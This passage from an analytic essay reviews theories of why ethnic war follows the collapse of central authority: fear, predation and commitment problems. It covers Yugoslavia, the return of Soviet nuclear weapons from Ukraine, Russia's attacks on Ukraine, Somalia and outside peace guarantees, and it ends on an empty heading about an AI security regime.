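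Mueller's evidence partly supports Posen, who had said that small bands would matter a great deal. But Posen thought they were fanatics whom political leaders could hardly control, while Mueller found mostly criminals whom leaders had invited in and the security services loosely directed. In Mueller's account, the absence of impartial police comes before any general fear. Gunmen take over a town, their victims flee to places where gunmen of their own group are in charge, and some of the refugees join those gunmen to take revenge. The security dilemma then helps to explain how the violence spread, but is less useful for explaining how it began.

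The two accounts also differ on outside intervention. Posen foresaw a long and heavy military commitment. Mueller thought almost any disciplined army of reasonable size could have policed the thugs fairly easily, but that governments were deterred by their belief that the hatreds were immovable. About 60,000 NATO-led troops entered Bosnia at the end of 1995 and met almost no resistance, but the parties had already signed a peace agreement, so the troops' success does not show what they could have done in 1992. Mueller treated the Srebrenica massacre of 1995 as a partial exception to his account, because what appears to have been the regular Bosnian Serb army methodically killed thousands of Muslim men.

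### Does mixed settlement cause war?

Where people lived in Yugoslavia lends some support to Posen's argument about ethnic islands. Slovenia had few Serbs, and the army gave up its attempt to hold the republic after ten days of fighting. Macedonia also had few Serbs and left without a war. The worst violence came in Bosnia, where the three peoples were thoroughly intermingled.

Croatia fits Posen's account less neatly. The Serb revolt started around Knin, where Serbs formed a large majority, while many Serbs who lived among Croats in cities such as Zagreb never took up arms. Saideman would expect this pattern, because a compact group lacks the exposure that restrains a scattered one. In his Duck of Minerva essay, he added that in many of the classic cases somebody had to bring in outsiders to start the violence.

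In *The Geography of Ethnic Violence* (2003), Monica Duffy Toft analyzed ethnic groups worldwide and found that those living together as a regional majority were the most likely to fight, while dispersed and urban groups were the least likely. A concentrated majority can regard the region as its homeland and has the numbers to claim it. The government may refuse to let one region go because others would then ask for the same. War becomes likely when both sides treat the land as indivisible. Toft contrasts Tatarstan, where Tatars made up just under half the population and Russia bargained, with Chechnya, where Chechens were a clear majority and Russia fought a war. Abkhazia, in Georgia, fits her argument poorly, because the Abkhaz were less than a fifth of its people and still fought, with outside help.

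Toft and Posen asked partly different questions. She wanted to know which groups rebel against a state, and he wanted to know when neighbouring groups attack each other where their populations are mixed. Both can be right if concentrated groups start wars and ethnic islands make those wars spread. But her evidence counts against the simple rule that more mixing means more danger, and she explains why concentrated groups fight without relying on fear of slaughter.

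The disagreement matters in practice, because if mixing populations causes war, separating them might end it. Chaim Kaufmann drew that conclusion in *Possible and Impossible Solutions to Ethnic Civil Wars* (1996). He argued that massacre and wartime propaganda harden identities until nobody can safely rely on the other side's goodwill. While the populations remain intermingled, each has to fear attack and gains by driving the other out first. He thought power-sharing could not work under those conditions, so outsiders should help people move to regions they can defend. He cared more about separating the populations than about drawing a new border, since a border that leaves pockets of people on the wrong side may make things worse.

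Nicholas Sambanis tested the idea statistically in *Partition as a Solution to Ethnic War* (2000). He assembled data on about 125 civil wars since 1945, some twenty of which had led to partition, and found that partition did not significantly reduce the chance of the war starting again. Gagnon had already pointed out the paradox that the regions most dangerous to peace in the twentieth century tended to be ones that had been partitioned along ethnic or religious lines.

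Kaufmann's side could answer that many of those partitions had left large minorities behind. In *Partitioning to Peace* (2008), Carter Johnson measured how completely each partition had separated the groups and found that where separation was complete, war did not return for at least five years. There are few such cases, however, and Sambanis and Jonah Schulhofer-Wohl, in *What's in a Line?* (2009), again found no dependable benefit from partition. Counting separation as a success also raises a moral difficulty when it comes about through expulsion. In Croatia, Croats and Serbs were separated in August 1995, when the Croatian army retook the Krajina and most of its Serbs fled, and the two peoples have not fought there since.

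Saideman thought Posen's version of the theory implied partition, although Posen did not recommend it in 1993. He also cited a study of Iraq during the American troop surge of 2007, which found that violence did not correlate with how mixed Sunni and Shia neighbourhoods were. When a neighbourhood became homogeneous, the violence moved elsewhere, and the cleansed areas served as bases for new attacks. This is hard to reconcile with the view that people in mixed towns fight mainly for their own safety.

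### Why Posen expected peace between Russia and Ukraine

Posen gave the former Soviet nuclear weapons in Russia and Ukraine much of the credit for keeping the peace, but he had other reasons for optimism. Russians and Ukrainians had no record of large-scale military rivalry. The memory most likely to divide them was the famine of the early 1930s, which killed millions, and Ukraine's president, Leonid Kravchuk, blamed the Bolsheviks for it, not the Russians. Ukrainians had made up about a quarter of the Soviet officer corps. Most Russians in Ukraine had voted for its independence.

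The settlement pattern was also reassuring. Ukraine's 12 million Russians, 21 per cent of its population, mostly lived close to one another and near the Russian border or the Black Sea coast, and many of them served in the new Ukrainian army. Russia could rescue them later if it ever had to. It also had three times Ukraine's population and wealth and could expect to keep that lead, so it had no need to act before its advantage shrank.

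Posen also saw danger signs. Sergei Baburin, who led a nationalist bloc in the Russian parliament, had told the Ukrainian ambassador that Ukraine must reunite with Russia or there would be war. Rukh, Ukraine's main pro-independence party, seemed to be drifting towards a harsher nationalism. Posen said he would worry more if Ukraine purged Russians from its army while Russia's forces declined steeply, if small terrorist groups appeared, or if Ukraine found powerful allies while Russia stood alone.

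Posen's sharpest warning was about Ukraine's nuclear weapons. Ukraine had promised to give them up, which he saw gave even an aggressive Russian nationalist a reason to wait, since attacking would be much less risky later. "Once the last weapon is gone", he wrote, Russian nationalists might become much more assertive. Ukraine would then have to rely on nationalism to motivate an army that could not match Russia's in any other way. He therefore wanted the West to stretch out the withdrawal for as long as START I allowed.

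### How the Soviet arsenal came back to Russia

When the Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991, its strategic weapons, those able to reach the United States, were in four of the new states. Russia had most of them, and the other three held roughly the following.

| | Strategic weapons in 1991 | Last warheads left |
|---|---|---|
| **Ukraine** | 176 missiles and 44 bombers, with about 1,900 warheads | June 1996 |
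| **Kazakhstan** | 104 missiles and 40 bombers, with about 1,400 warheads | April 1995 |
| **Belarus** | 81 missiles, with 81 warheads | November 1996 |

Ukraine also had several thousand shorter-range tactical weapons, which were shipped out first. Kravchuk halted the shipments for some weeks in March 1992, saying he could not be sure Russia was destroying the weapons, but the last ones had gone by May. Posen put the remaining strategic warheads at somewhat more than 1,200, which is close to the number on the missiles alone.

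Moscow held launch control throughout. The successor states agreed at the end of December 1991 that the Russian president would decide on any use of the nuclear weapons with the consent of the leaders of Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. This gave those three leaders a formal veto, but the codes and communications ran through the Russian command, and none of them could physically block a launch or order one. Ukraine took administrative charge of the strategic forces on its territory in 1992, and paid and housed the troops who looked after the missiles.

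In May 1992 the four states and the United States signed the Lisbon Protocol, which made all four states parties to START I. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan also promised to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) as non-nuclear states. Ukraine's parliament hesitated, then approved START I in November 1993 with conditions under which Ukraine would give up only 36 per cent of its launchers and 42 per cent of its warheads. Presidents Clinton, Yeltsin and Kravchuk broke the deadlock with the Trilateral Statement of January 1994. Ukraine would send all its warheads to Russia, Russia would return reactor fuel in exchange for the uranium in them, and the United States would help to pay. In the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994, Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force against it. They also promised to seek action in the UN Security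 Council if anyone attacked or threatened Ukraine with nuclear weapons, but none promised to defend it.

The Soviet Union's most dangerous weapons, its nuclear warheads, changed hands without a shot, which is a striking exception to Posen's account of arms depots. His own reasoning suggests why, since a group can use stolen rifles the same night, whereas a stolen warhead without its codes adds nothing to the group's strength for a long time. The two strongest outside powers also wanted the same result and were ready to pay for it. They did not follow Posen's timetable. START I gave its members seven years from December 1994, and Ukraine's last warhead left five and a half years before that deadline.

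### Could Ukraine have kept usable weapons?

The best-known argument for Ukraine keeping its nuclear weapons came from John Mearsheimer, a realist at the University of Chicago. In *Case for Ukrainian Nuclear Deterrent*, Mearsheimer (1993) accepted that more nuclear states would mean more chances of accident, theft or an irrational decision. But he thought that proliferation sometimes promotes peace, and that post-Cold War Europe would be most stable if all its great powers, among which he counted Ukraine and Germany, had secure nuclear forces. He feared that Russia would otherwise reconquer Ukraine, and warned that such a war might bring ethnic cleansing, millions of refugees and damage to Ukraine's 14 working nuclear reactors. Russian troops seized the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power station in March 2022.

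This goes much further than Posen's advice. If the West had followed his advice, the last warheads would have left Ukraine around 2001, thirteen years before Russia first attacked. Only a permanent Ukrainian nuclear arsenal could have deterred Russia in 2014 or 2022.

It is doubtful that Ukraine could have had its own nuclear deterrent. Its assets included a large missile factory at Dnipropetrovsk and engineers in Kharkiv who had designed missile guidance systems. But it would have had to replace the Russian controls on the warheads and then maintain them without any plants of its own for making warheads or enriching uranium. The missiles had been built to reach the United States and were poorly suited to targets in nearby western Russia. Ukraine would also have had to pay for all this when its prices rose about a hundredfold in a single year.

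Mariana Budjeryn, in *Inheriting the Bomb* (2022), gives more weight to politics than to engineering. In her account, Ukraine probably had the skills to establish control of the weapons in time, and its leaders insisted that they had rightfully inherited them. But keeping them would have meant defying the NPT, which had no place for a state that inherited a bomb, and alienating the Western governments whose recognition and money the new country needed. Ukrainian officials mostly used their claim of ownership to bargain for compensation and promises of security. Russia would also have had months or more to see Ukraine taking control, and good reason to attack before it finished.

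### 2014 and 2022

The last nuclear warhead left Ukraine in June 1996, nearly eighteen years before Russia seized Crimea in early 2014, so the loss of the weapons can at most have made the attack possible. Ivan Stanojević therefore used Posen's 1993 model in *Bezbednosna dilema u Ukrajini* ("security dilemma in Ukraine") to ask which circumstances had changed before the fighting.

Several of Posen's warning signs were missing in Ukraine in 2014. The country was officially neutral and had no powerful ally. Nobody was persecuting the Russians of Crimea, and Posen had doubted in a footnote that Russian nationalists feared for them, since they were the clear majority on an easily defended peninsula. He thought Russians wanted Crimea as a national achievement and Ukrainians feared that giving way would bring further demands. Crimea also mattered strategically to both sides, because whoever held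 it and its fleet could dominate Odessa's seaborne trade.

Violent bands did appear in the Donbas region of eastern Ukraine, though some of the most important came from outside it. In April 2014 the former Russian security officer Igor Girkin led about fifty armed men from Crimea into the town of Sloviansk. That resembles Mueller's account more than a slow build-up of fear between neighbours. Moore, in *Is Crimea’s Ethnic Conflict Banal?*, asked in 2014 whether Mueller's thesis applied to Crimea, but the decisive force there was the regular Russian army in unmarked uniforms.

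Posen explains both attacks by fear of a shifting balance of power. In *Putin's Preventive War* he argued that Ukrainian membership of NATO would have shifted the balance irreversibly against Russia, and that American and allied training and arms for Ukraine were making membership harder to prevent every year. Russia's chance to prevent it was therefore shrinking in 2022. He cited Avril Haines, then the American director of national intelligence, who had said much the same about Putin's reasoning. In the excerpt published on the website Russia Matters, he judged that Russia probably acted preventively in 2014 too. He also conceded that after 2014 the West may have had no way to help Ukraine deter Russia without threatening Russia with a new NATO ally on its border. Here the security dilemma does apply, since Ukraine armed because Russia had attacked it, and Russia could then treat the arming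 as a threat.

Goldgeier and Taylor (2025), in *NATO Did Not Cause Putin's Imperial War*, answered that Russia attacked for gain. France and Germany had blocked a formal path to NATO membership for Ukraine in 2008, later American presidents did not revive it, and German chancellor Olaf Scholz told Putin shortly before the invasion that Ukraine would not join for thirty years. By 2014 the United States had withdrawn 80 per cent of its troops and all of its roughly 6,000 main battle tanks from Europe. Putin had told a German diplomat in 1994 that Crimea and eastern Ukraine had always been Russian land, and had told President Bush in 2008 that Ukraine was "not even a state". He spent much of the pandemic writing a long essay arguing that Russians and Ukrainians were one people.

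Hughes (2023), in *Plan Z*, reached a similar conclusion. He identified four questions on which the two explanations make different predictions, and on each he found the evidence hard to reconcile with a Russia that mainly sought security.

A leader's belief that time is running out fits both explanations, because an aggressor whose target is getting stronger has as much reason to strike early as a frightened neighbour does. Posen conceded this in 1993. Goldgeier and Taylor also describe Putin as believing that time was running out. In early 2021 the Ukrainian government moved against the television channels and party of Viktor Medvedchuk, Putin's closest ally in the country, and Putin concluded that he was losing Ukraine.

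Russia's responses to offers of security without control of Ukraine are better evidence. Goldgeier and Taylor report that Putin turned down a proposal early in the war that would have kept Ukraine out of NATO, and that in 2025 he rejected an American plan that also offered him recognition of his conquests. These refusals suggest predation, but they aren't conclusive, because a frightened state might also refuse a promise that the next American president could withdraw. Goldgeier, Taylor and Posen (2026) came no closer to agreement in *Correspondence*, their published exchange, although Posen accepted that Russia's motives need not have been solely preventive and asked only that readers take the preventive explanation seriously.

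Russia's conduct in the territory it occupies is harder for Posen to explain. Russian authorities have imposed their language and school curriculum, pressed residents to take Russian citizenship and deported thousands of children. Goldgeier and Taylor see no connection between these acts and the safety of Russia's borders. Posen's 1993 theory could supply one. It treats a people's solidarity as a military capability, so a state that feared Ukrainian solidarity might try to destroy it. But if the theory can count even forced assimilation as a security measure, such evidence can neither refute nor support it.

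Posen's forecast holds up best in its claim about deterrence. He expected Russian nationalists, who had been waiting until an attack became safer, to grow bolder after the last warhead left Ukraine. Nuclear weapons would have made them hesitate for the same reason they would have restrained a frightened government. The invasions are therefore consistent with his warning about disarmament, even if Goldgeier and Taylor are right about why Russia invaded.

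## How often does the end of a central authority lead to war, and what explains it?

The Soviet Union dissolved into 15 states in December 1991, and six of them had gone to war by the end of 1994. Azerbaijan, Georgia, Moldova and Tajikistan had serious fighting on their own territory by 1992. Armenia was fighting Azerbaijan over the mainly Armenian region of Nagorno-Karabakh, and Russia sent its army into its breakaway republic of Chechnya in December 1994. The other nine avoided war in the 1990s, although some seemed at risk of it. Russians made up more than a third of the population in Kazakhstan and Latvia and about 30 per cent in Estonia, and Estonia and Latvia refused most of their Russian residents automatic citizenship.

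Czechoslovakia split on 1 January 1993 without any fighting. Lake and Rothchild (1996), in *Containing Fear*, use it as their example of two groups that quarrelled over money and still preferred a negotiated separation to war. The two governments divided most federal property, including much of the army's equipment, roughly two to one, in line with population. Few Czechs lived in Slovakia and few Slovaks in the Czech lands, so neither side had the stranded groups of kin that Posen called islands. Because so many conditions favoured peace, the case can't show which of them prevented war.

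Six states out of 15 is a high rate, but the rate is much lower if one counts pairs of neighbouring nationalities. The last Soviet census listed more than a hundred nationalities, so many neighbouring pairs lost the same protector at once, and very few of them fought. Fearon and Laitin (1996), in *Explaining Interethnic Cooperation*, made this point about ethnic violence in general. They compared the violence in sub-Saharan Africa in the 1960s and 1970s with the number of opportunities for it, and found that in an average year only about five in 10,000 pairs of neighbouring groups had a recorded violent conflict.

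They explained this peace with a model in which people from two groups meet at random and can cheat each other. In one version, the victim's whole group responds to cheating by refusing to deal with the cheat's whole group, and fear of this rupture keeps individuals honest. In the other, the victim's group ignores the offence because it expects the cheat's own group to punish him. Neither arrangement needs a state, which may be why so many neighbours stay at peace when a state disappears. The first is fragile, though, because one quarrel can set off the rupture. The second can survive any number of quarrels as long as each group's elders can still discipline its young men.

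### The first two years of independence

The best-known estimate of the danger in new states comes from Fearon and Laitin (2003), *Ethnicity, Insurgency, and Civil War*, which uses data on 161 countries from 1945 to 1999. They counted a conflict as a civil war if it pitted a state against an organised group, killed at least 1,000 people in all and 100 a year on average, and killed at least 100 on each side. That gave them 127 wars in 6,610 country-years, or just under two new wars per country per century. They then estimated how much various conditions changed the odds that a war would start in a given year.

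The odds of a civil war starting were 5.25 times as high in a state's first two years of independence as in other years. For an otherwise typical country, this meant an 11 per cent chance of civil war within two years, about the same risk it would otherwise face over a decade. Given the standard error, the true multiple could plausibly be anywhere from about 2.7 to 10. Using the Correlates of War project's older list of wars gave an estimate nearer three, so the added danger is real but its size is uncertain.

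The Soviet successors did worse than that. Excluding Russia, which inherited the old state's institutions, four of the 14 had a civil war almost at once. This may reflect something about communist collapse, or only chance in a small sample.

Independence is also an imperfect stand-in for the failure of a central authority. Many colonies inherited a working police force from the departing empire, and Somalia's government collapsed in 1991, three decades after independence. Fearon and Laitin counted the complete collapse of authority inside an existing state as political instability, along with less drastic regime changes. They found that instability in the previous three years raised the odds of war by 67 per cent. The increase for collapse alone may be much higher, but their published estimate doesn't separate it.

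Fearon and Laitin found that more ethnically mixed countries were no likelier to have a civil war once they allowed for income. Each $1,000 less in income per head (in 1985 dollars) was associated with 41 per cent higher odds of war. They took income mainly as a sign of how good a state's police and army were. They argued that a few hundred or a few thousand rebels are enough for a civil war if the state is too weak to find them, and that grievances are too common to explain where such wars occur.

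Some of their most telling evidence concerns protection from outside. Before 1990, France stood ready to send troops to support the governments of its former African colonies. Those 16 states had three civil wars in that period, a rate of 0.65 per hundred country-years. The other 25 states of sub-Saharan Africa had 17, a rate of 2.4. With other conditions taken into account, French backing went with almost a threefold reduction in the odds, though the result fell a little short of the usual standard of statistical significance. The Soviet satellites had no civil wars at all before 1991. An authority that props up a government from abroad seems to prevent rebellion as a domestic one does, and its withdrawal is a smaller version of the same loss. (The peace says nothing about whether people liked being protected in this way.)

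### Two looted arsenals

Posen expected abandoned weapons to be among the quickest routes from collapse to war. In Albania, pyramid investment schemes failed in early 1997 and wiped out the savings of much of the population. By March the army and police had dissolved and crowds were emptying the weapons depots. By the usual estimates, they took more than half a million small arms and hundreds of millions of rounds of ammunition, in a country of just over three million people. About 2,000 people died in the violence that year. Yet the north and south never went to war with each other, though many outsiders had feared they would. An Italian-led force of about 7,000 soldiers arrived in April, and in June voters replaced the government.

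In Posen's account, each group is tempted to reach the arms depots before the other does. In Albania nearly everybody reached them, so no group gained a lead that it had to use quickly. Many of the rifles went over the border to Kosovo, where Albanian guerrillas were beginning a revolt against Serbia that became a war in 1998.

Libya in 2011 followed a similar course at first. American officials estimated that Muammar Gaddafi's government had acquired about 20,000 shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missiles, and by early 2012 the teams sent to find them had accounted for about 5,000. Militias from different towns kept the weapons they had seized and refused to disband, but full civil war did not return until 2014. Tuareg fighters who had served Gaddafi took their weapons home to northern Mali and began a rebellion there in January 2012. In both cases the looted weapons fed a war in a neighbouring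 country before they fed one at home, if they ever did. This suggests that arms are most dangerous where a dispute already exists and one side has lacked weapons.

### Fear of a state that might fail

Cross-national figures show that new and unstable states are dangerous, but they don't establish why, because a weak state gives people both more to fear and more to gain from violence. Lake and Rothchild argued that intense ethnic conflict most often comes from a group's fears about its future, which arise when the state can no longer arbitrate between groups or credibly promise to protect them.

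Lake and Rothchild borrowed the term "emerging anarchy" from Posen, who used it for groups reacting to a collapse that is happening or has happened. They argued that if one plausible future is frightening enough, groups may begin to arm while the government still works, which then helps to bring it down. In the two-group game, arming began once the authority had lost half its power to punish, but on this account it could begin as soon as the groups expected that loss. Lake and Rothchild added that a government that rules mostly by force is weaker than it looks, because a strong one can rely on people accepting its authority.

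They also asked why frightened groups don't simply make a deal. War destroys things the parties could have shared, so there should always be some agreement that leaves both better off than fighting would. Part of their answer is that each group has information it will not share. It may exaggerate its strength to get better terms, or hide an aggressive plan to avoid condemnation. Even a group that sincerely wants peace can't prove how well it would fight by revealing its battle plan, because the plan would then stop working. A government can ease this problem by acting as an arbitrator, since leaders will tell an arbitrator things they would never tell a rival, but the groups lose that arbitrator when the state collapses.

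Lake and Rothchild wrote that peaceful relations between groups rest on "ethnic contracts", which may be constitutions or just understandings between leaders. These contracts contain safeguards, such as vetoes, guaranteed shares of office, or minority control of an important part of the economy, as white South Africans and Chinese Malaysians had. One of their examples was the balance of Serbs and Croats in Croatia's police. When the new Croatian government set out to replace Serbian officers in 1990, it was removing a safeguard, and Serbs had reason to question its intentions.

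A group may also fight over a danger it considers unlikely. Lake and Rothchild took this point from the political scientist Barry Weingast, whose model shows that a small change in one group's beliefs about another can lead to massive violence. If a massacre would be a hundred times worse for a group than fighting now, the group will fight when it puts the chance of a massacre above one in a hundred, even if it thinks its neighbour is almost certainly harmless.

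Fear of this kind is hard to test as an explanation for war, because every group can imagine its neighbours turning on it, yet most groups stay at peace. Lake and Rothchild said that state weakness was a necessary condition for ethnic violence, and contrasted the war zones with Belgium, where politics is polarised between language groups but the state is robust. But they also held that fear can itself weaken a state, so an observer who finds a weak state and a frightened population just before a war can't tell which came first.

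### Attackers who are not afraid

Predators would attack even if they felt safe, so a security dilemma isn't needed to explain their attacks. In *The Intra-State Security Dilemma* (1999), Roe asked whether and when an ethnic conflict is a "tragedy" in Butterfield's sense. In later articles he broadened the term "security dilemma" to cover tight, regular and loose varieties. The political scientist Shiping Tang objected that Roe had by then dropped the condition that neither side has malign intentions, and that without it the term no longer describes anything distinctive.

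Tang set out his objection in *The security dilemma and ethnic conflict* (2010), which shares its main title with Posen's article. He distinguished a spiral, in which relations get steadily worse, from a security dilemma, in which they get worse although neither side intends to threaten the other. In his view, the early Cold War was a spiral but not a security dilemma, because Stalin's intentions were malign from the start. He also argued that choosing to conquer others is a malign intention even when a group does it to be safe, and that calling the conquest defensive makes it sound more innocent than it is. By that standard, a group that invades its neighbour to rescue an island of its kin is no longer in a security dilemma, though Posen would say that the dilemma drove it to invade.

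In *Civil War and the Security Dilemma* (1999), Jack Snyder and Robert Jervis saw civil war in a failed state as close to Hobbes's state of nature, but they also recognised that fear and predation often reinforce each other. Predators frighten their neighbours into arming, and people who first armed to protect themselves can come to live by plunder.

The state may also be the predator. Orchard (2004) argued in a conference paper, *The State as Villain*, that Posen, like Lake and Rothchild, treats the state as something that merely weakens or vanishes, when weak governments often act viciously. His example was Somalia, which many people regard as the purest case of anarchy after the Cold War. Somalis largely shared an ethnicity and religion but were divided into six large clan families. General Mohamed Siad Barre took power in a 1969 coup. After he lost a war against Ethiopia in 1977–78, officers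 who had failed to overthrow him formed the first armed opposition, and a second rebel movement followed in 1981.

Barre responded by trying to destroy the other clans' ability to resist. His army raided villages, wrecked the reservoirs that nomads depended on, and then armed loyal clans and encouraged them to attack disloyal ones. He claimed that Somalia was feeding 1.4 million refugees when the number was probably closer to 400,000, and used the surplus food aid to feed his soldiers. In 1988, when rebels from the Isaaq clan took the northern city of Hargeisa, the government flattened it with aircraft and artillery. Foreign aid, which had included about $100 million a year from the United States, had almost stopped by 1990. Barre fled the capital in January 1991, and no rebel group was strong enough to take his place.

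The clans had therefore been fighting for years before anarchy began, and the central authority had caused much of the fighting. Orchard called this condition an "insecurity dilemma", a term he borrowed from the political scientist Brian Job, in which the main threats are those that a regime and its people pose to each other. He also cited Saideman and two colleagues, who had pointed out that committing genocide usually takes a state's resources. If the government is the main danger, its collapse might even make some groups safer.

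Events after Barre's fall fit the older theory better. The victors in the capital, Mogadishu, belonged to one movement and one clan family, the Hawiye. They soon split between the new president, Ali Mahdi, and the military commander, Mohamed Farah Aidid, whose sub-clans then fought a ruinous war over the city. Groups that had united against Barre turned on each other once nobody ruled them. But both men wanted to govern Somalia, so ambition explains the split at least as well as fear does.

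Orchard also questioned how fear of a future collapse could start a war. If the state still functions, he asked, why does it do nothing about groups that are arming? In Somalia the state did a great deal and made things worse. Other governments have calmed such fears, and the theories of emerging anarchy do little to explain the difference.

### A bargain that will not hold

The political scientist James Fearon argued in the 1990s that war can also start between two groups that understand each other perfectly and don't want to fight. A new state's majority may offer its minority fair treatment, and may even mean it. But once the majority has built up an army and police force, it will be able to withdraw the offer, and the minority will be too weak to resist. The minority may therefore fight while it still can.

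Suppose a majority and a minority are dividing something worth 1, such as control of a region and its revenues, and will settle the final division only after the majority has consolidated its power. If they fight, the winner takes everything, and the minority loses 0.1 from the fighting whoever wins.

| | Now | After the majority consolidates |
|---|---|---|
| **Minority's chance of winning a war** | 0.5 | 0.2 |
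| **What fighting is worth to the minority** | 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 | 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 |

The majority now promises the minority half. The minority would gladly take it, because half is better than the 0.4 that it can expect from fighting. But it also knows that, later on, a war will be worth only 0.1 to it, so the majority will need to concede only 0.1 to keep the peace. It expects to get 0.1 if it waits and 0.4 if it fights, so it fights. (An offer of a third would fail even if the minority trusted it completely, since a third is less than 0.4.)

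If the majority also loses 0.1 by fighting, war is worth 0.4 to it too, so both sides would have preferred a deal in which the majority kept its promise and each got half. They fail to make that deal even though neither is mistaken about the other's strength, and the majority need not hate anyone. In the earlier calculation about windows, a group attacked because it feared that its neighbour would force a war later. Here, the minority knows that there will be no later war, and it fights to avoid a peace in which it has to take whatever the majority gives.

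The example also shows two ways to avoid war. The majority could immediately hand over something worth 0.3 that it couldn't take back, which would give the minority 0.4 in total with the 0.1 it can expect later. Or it could let the minority keep its own armed force, so that the minority's chance of winning stayed at 0.5 and the majority would still have to concede 0.4 later. But giving up territory or tolerating a second army is hard for any new government, and a government that does either may face the same demand from its next minority.

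Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) generalised the argument, showing that large, rapid shifts in power are the common mechanism behind three kinds of war that look quite different. The first is preventive war, as in the example. The second is preemptive attack. Suppose two sides dispute a prize worth 1, whoever strikes first wins with probability 0.65, and each side loses 0.1 by fighting. Each then expects 0.55 from striking first, and no division of the prize can give both sides 0.55. But only one side can strike first, and any war leaves them just 0.8 to share, so both could do better if they could bind themselves not to strike. The third kind arises when the disputed thing is itself a source of power, such as high ground, because whoever gives it up will be in a weaker position for the next round of bargaining.

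The explanations are harder to separate than their labels suggest. Preemption was central to Posen's security dilemma, but Powell analyzes it as a commitment problem. Lake and Rothchild had already argued that the security dilemma, in its usual broad sense, consists of poor information and the inability to make binding promises. They reserved the term for situations in which striking first gives an advantage.

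Powell also doubted that ignorance of the other side's strength or aims explains the longest wars. Fearon had observed that after a few years of fighting, both sides in an insurgency usually know each other's capabilities, tactics and resolve quite well. If ignorance were the cause, the war should then end, but of 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years and 39 at least ten. Powell also cited Britain in the 1930s, which became more willing to fight Hitler because it grew surer about what he wanted.

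He also argued that the yearly expense of self-protection can lead to war. A group that spends 3 per cent of the value of the stake each year guarding against its neighbour will have spent more after four years than the 10 per cent that a war costs in the example, and it may decide that removing the threat is cheaper. A shared authority spares both groups most of that expense, so they take it on when the authority fails.

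Nobody has measured how often the commitment problem starts wars. Fearon and Laitin's result for new states is consistent with it, and they cited Fearon's argument when they predicted that new states would be at greater risk. But they also based that prediction on a new state's loss of the empire's backing and its untested army. From the theory, one might have expected the Russians of Estonia and Latvia to revolt, since they were large minorities in states that were consolidating quickly and writing citizenship laws against them. The theory can explain the peace if Russia's lasting military advantage over both states meant that the minorities' position would not decline as much as the laws suggested. The European Union, which both governments wanted to join, also pressed them to soften the laws.

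### Do outside guarantees work?

If groups fight because nobody can hold them to a promise, an outsider who can do so should help them stop. The example shows roughly how reliable the outsider has to be. If a guarantor will enforce the minority's half share with probability g, and the minority otherwise gets 0.1, then waiting is worth 0.5g + 0.1(1 − g). This exceeds 0.4 only when g is above 0.75, so a guarantee won't change the minority's decision if it sees only an even chance that the guarantee will be honoured.

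In *Designing Transitions from Civil War* (1999), Barbara Walter counted 41 civil wars between 1940 and 1990. The combatants opened serious negotiations in 17 of them. Eight of the 17 ended in a settlement that kept the peace for at least five years, and in the other nine the parties went back to war. They had already signed an agreement in five of those nine (Greece, China, Laos, Chad and Uganda), so the terms themselves can hardly have been the main obstacle to peace.

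Walter argues that the most dangerous moment comes when the fighters have to disarm. Unlike two states that make peace, two factions in one country have to merge their armies, and each becomes less able to protect itself as it gives up weapons. She called this a security dilemma in reverse, and thought that each method the parties might use to manage it on their own would fail. If they keep some defences in place, the country still has rival armies. Disarming in matching steps doesn't help much, because weapons are easy to hide and a patient cheat can wait until the process is complete. A generous gesture, such as disarming first, is either so dangerous that no sensible leader would make it or carries so little risk that a deceiver could copy it.

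An outside force can check that both sides disarm, protect them while they do, and intervene if one attacks. In an earlier study (1997), Walter found that outside security guarantees backed by active peacekeeping forces were necessary for a settlement to succeed. But 17 negotiations are limited evidence for such a strong claim, and outsiders might have chosen to help where peace was already likely. On the second concern, Virginia Page Fortna found in *Does Peacekeeping Work?* (2008) that peacekeepers tend to go where peace is most fragile, and that the risk of another war is still less than half as great where they go.

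Walter thought that factions needed more than safety during disarmament, because whichever one wins the first election can prevent a fair second one. They therefore tend to ask for fixed shares of power, whatever the voters decide. In Colombia, the two main parties agreed in 1957 to share the presidency. In Rwanda, a power-sharing deal gave the government six of 22 offices and the rebels five.

Rwanda also had a guarantor, a UN force of about 2,500 troops. Extremists close to the government began the genocide in April 1994 and killed ten Belgian peacekeepers on its first day. Belgium then withdrew its contingent, and the Security Council cut the force to a few hundred. Two years later, Lake and Rothchild warned that an intervention the parties expect to fade may be worse than none. The commitment problem doesn't explain why the Rwandan deal failed, because the people who wrecked it didn't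 want anyone to keep it.

### What evidence would separate them?

Tang wanted to combine the explanations. He argued that anarchy permits a security dilemma but does not cause it, and that a genuine security dilemma seldom leads to war without something else. The spiral it sets off can then bring in the other causes scholars have blamed, including ambitious leaders, hatred and resentment. He rejected the offence–defence balance, calling it "a theoretical hoax" in a note. His scheme is more realistic than any single explanation, but a theory that allows for every cause cannot show which ones mattered in a particular war. Finding that out requires cases in which the explanations lead to different predictions.

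| | Fear | Predation | Commitment problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who attacks first** | Either side | The side that expects to gain most | The side whose strength is declining |
| **When it attacks** | After an alarming sign | When nobody can stop it | Before the other side consolidates |
| **Effect of reliable information about the other side's aims** | War becomes less likely | Little, unless it exposes the predator | Little |
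| **Response to a strong outside guarantee** | Accepts it | Refuses or evades it | Accepts it |

A willingness to accept guarantees separates predators from other groups, but it doesn't show whether a group has misread its neighbour's intentions or understands them and fears what the neighbour may do later. Information can, in principle, distinguish these two cases. If inspectors or mediators show that the neighbour has no plan to attack and the group calms down, it had misread its neighbour. A group facing a commitment problem never thought its neighbour was planning to attack, so the same information wouldn't reassure it.

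Predators' behaviour is harder to read than the table suggests. An aggressor may enter talks only to gain time, as a Zimbabwean rebel leader accused the prime minister of doing after negotiations failed in 1974. It may also accept peacekeepers whom it expects to push aside. Tang suggested judging a party's intentions by how it treats others who pose no threat to it, or by offering it some reassurance and seeing how it responds. Barre would have done badly on the first test, since he attacked nomads' water supplies. The second is risky for whoever goes first, the same problem Walter found with generous gestures.

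The large datasets can't settle the question because they record where and when each war began, but not who rejected which offer beforehand. Walter's cases include offers, but they begin once a war is under way, when each side has already seen what the other will do. The most useful comparison would follow groups from the first signs that their government was failing, including the many cases where nobody fought, and record which safeguards they lost, what their rivals offered them, and who backed the offers.

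## What would a global AI security regime be, and what would its members lose if it failed?

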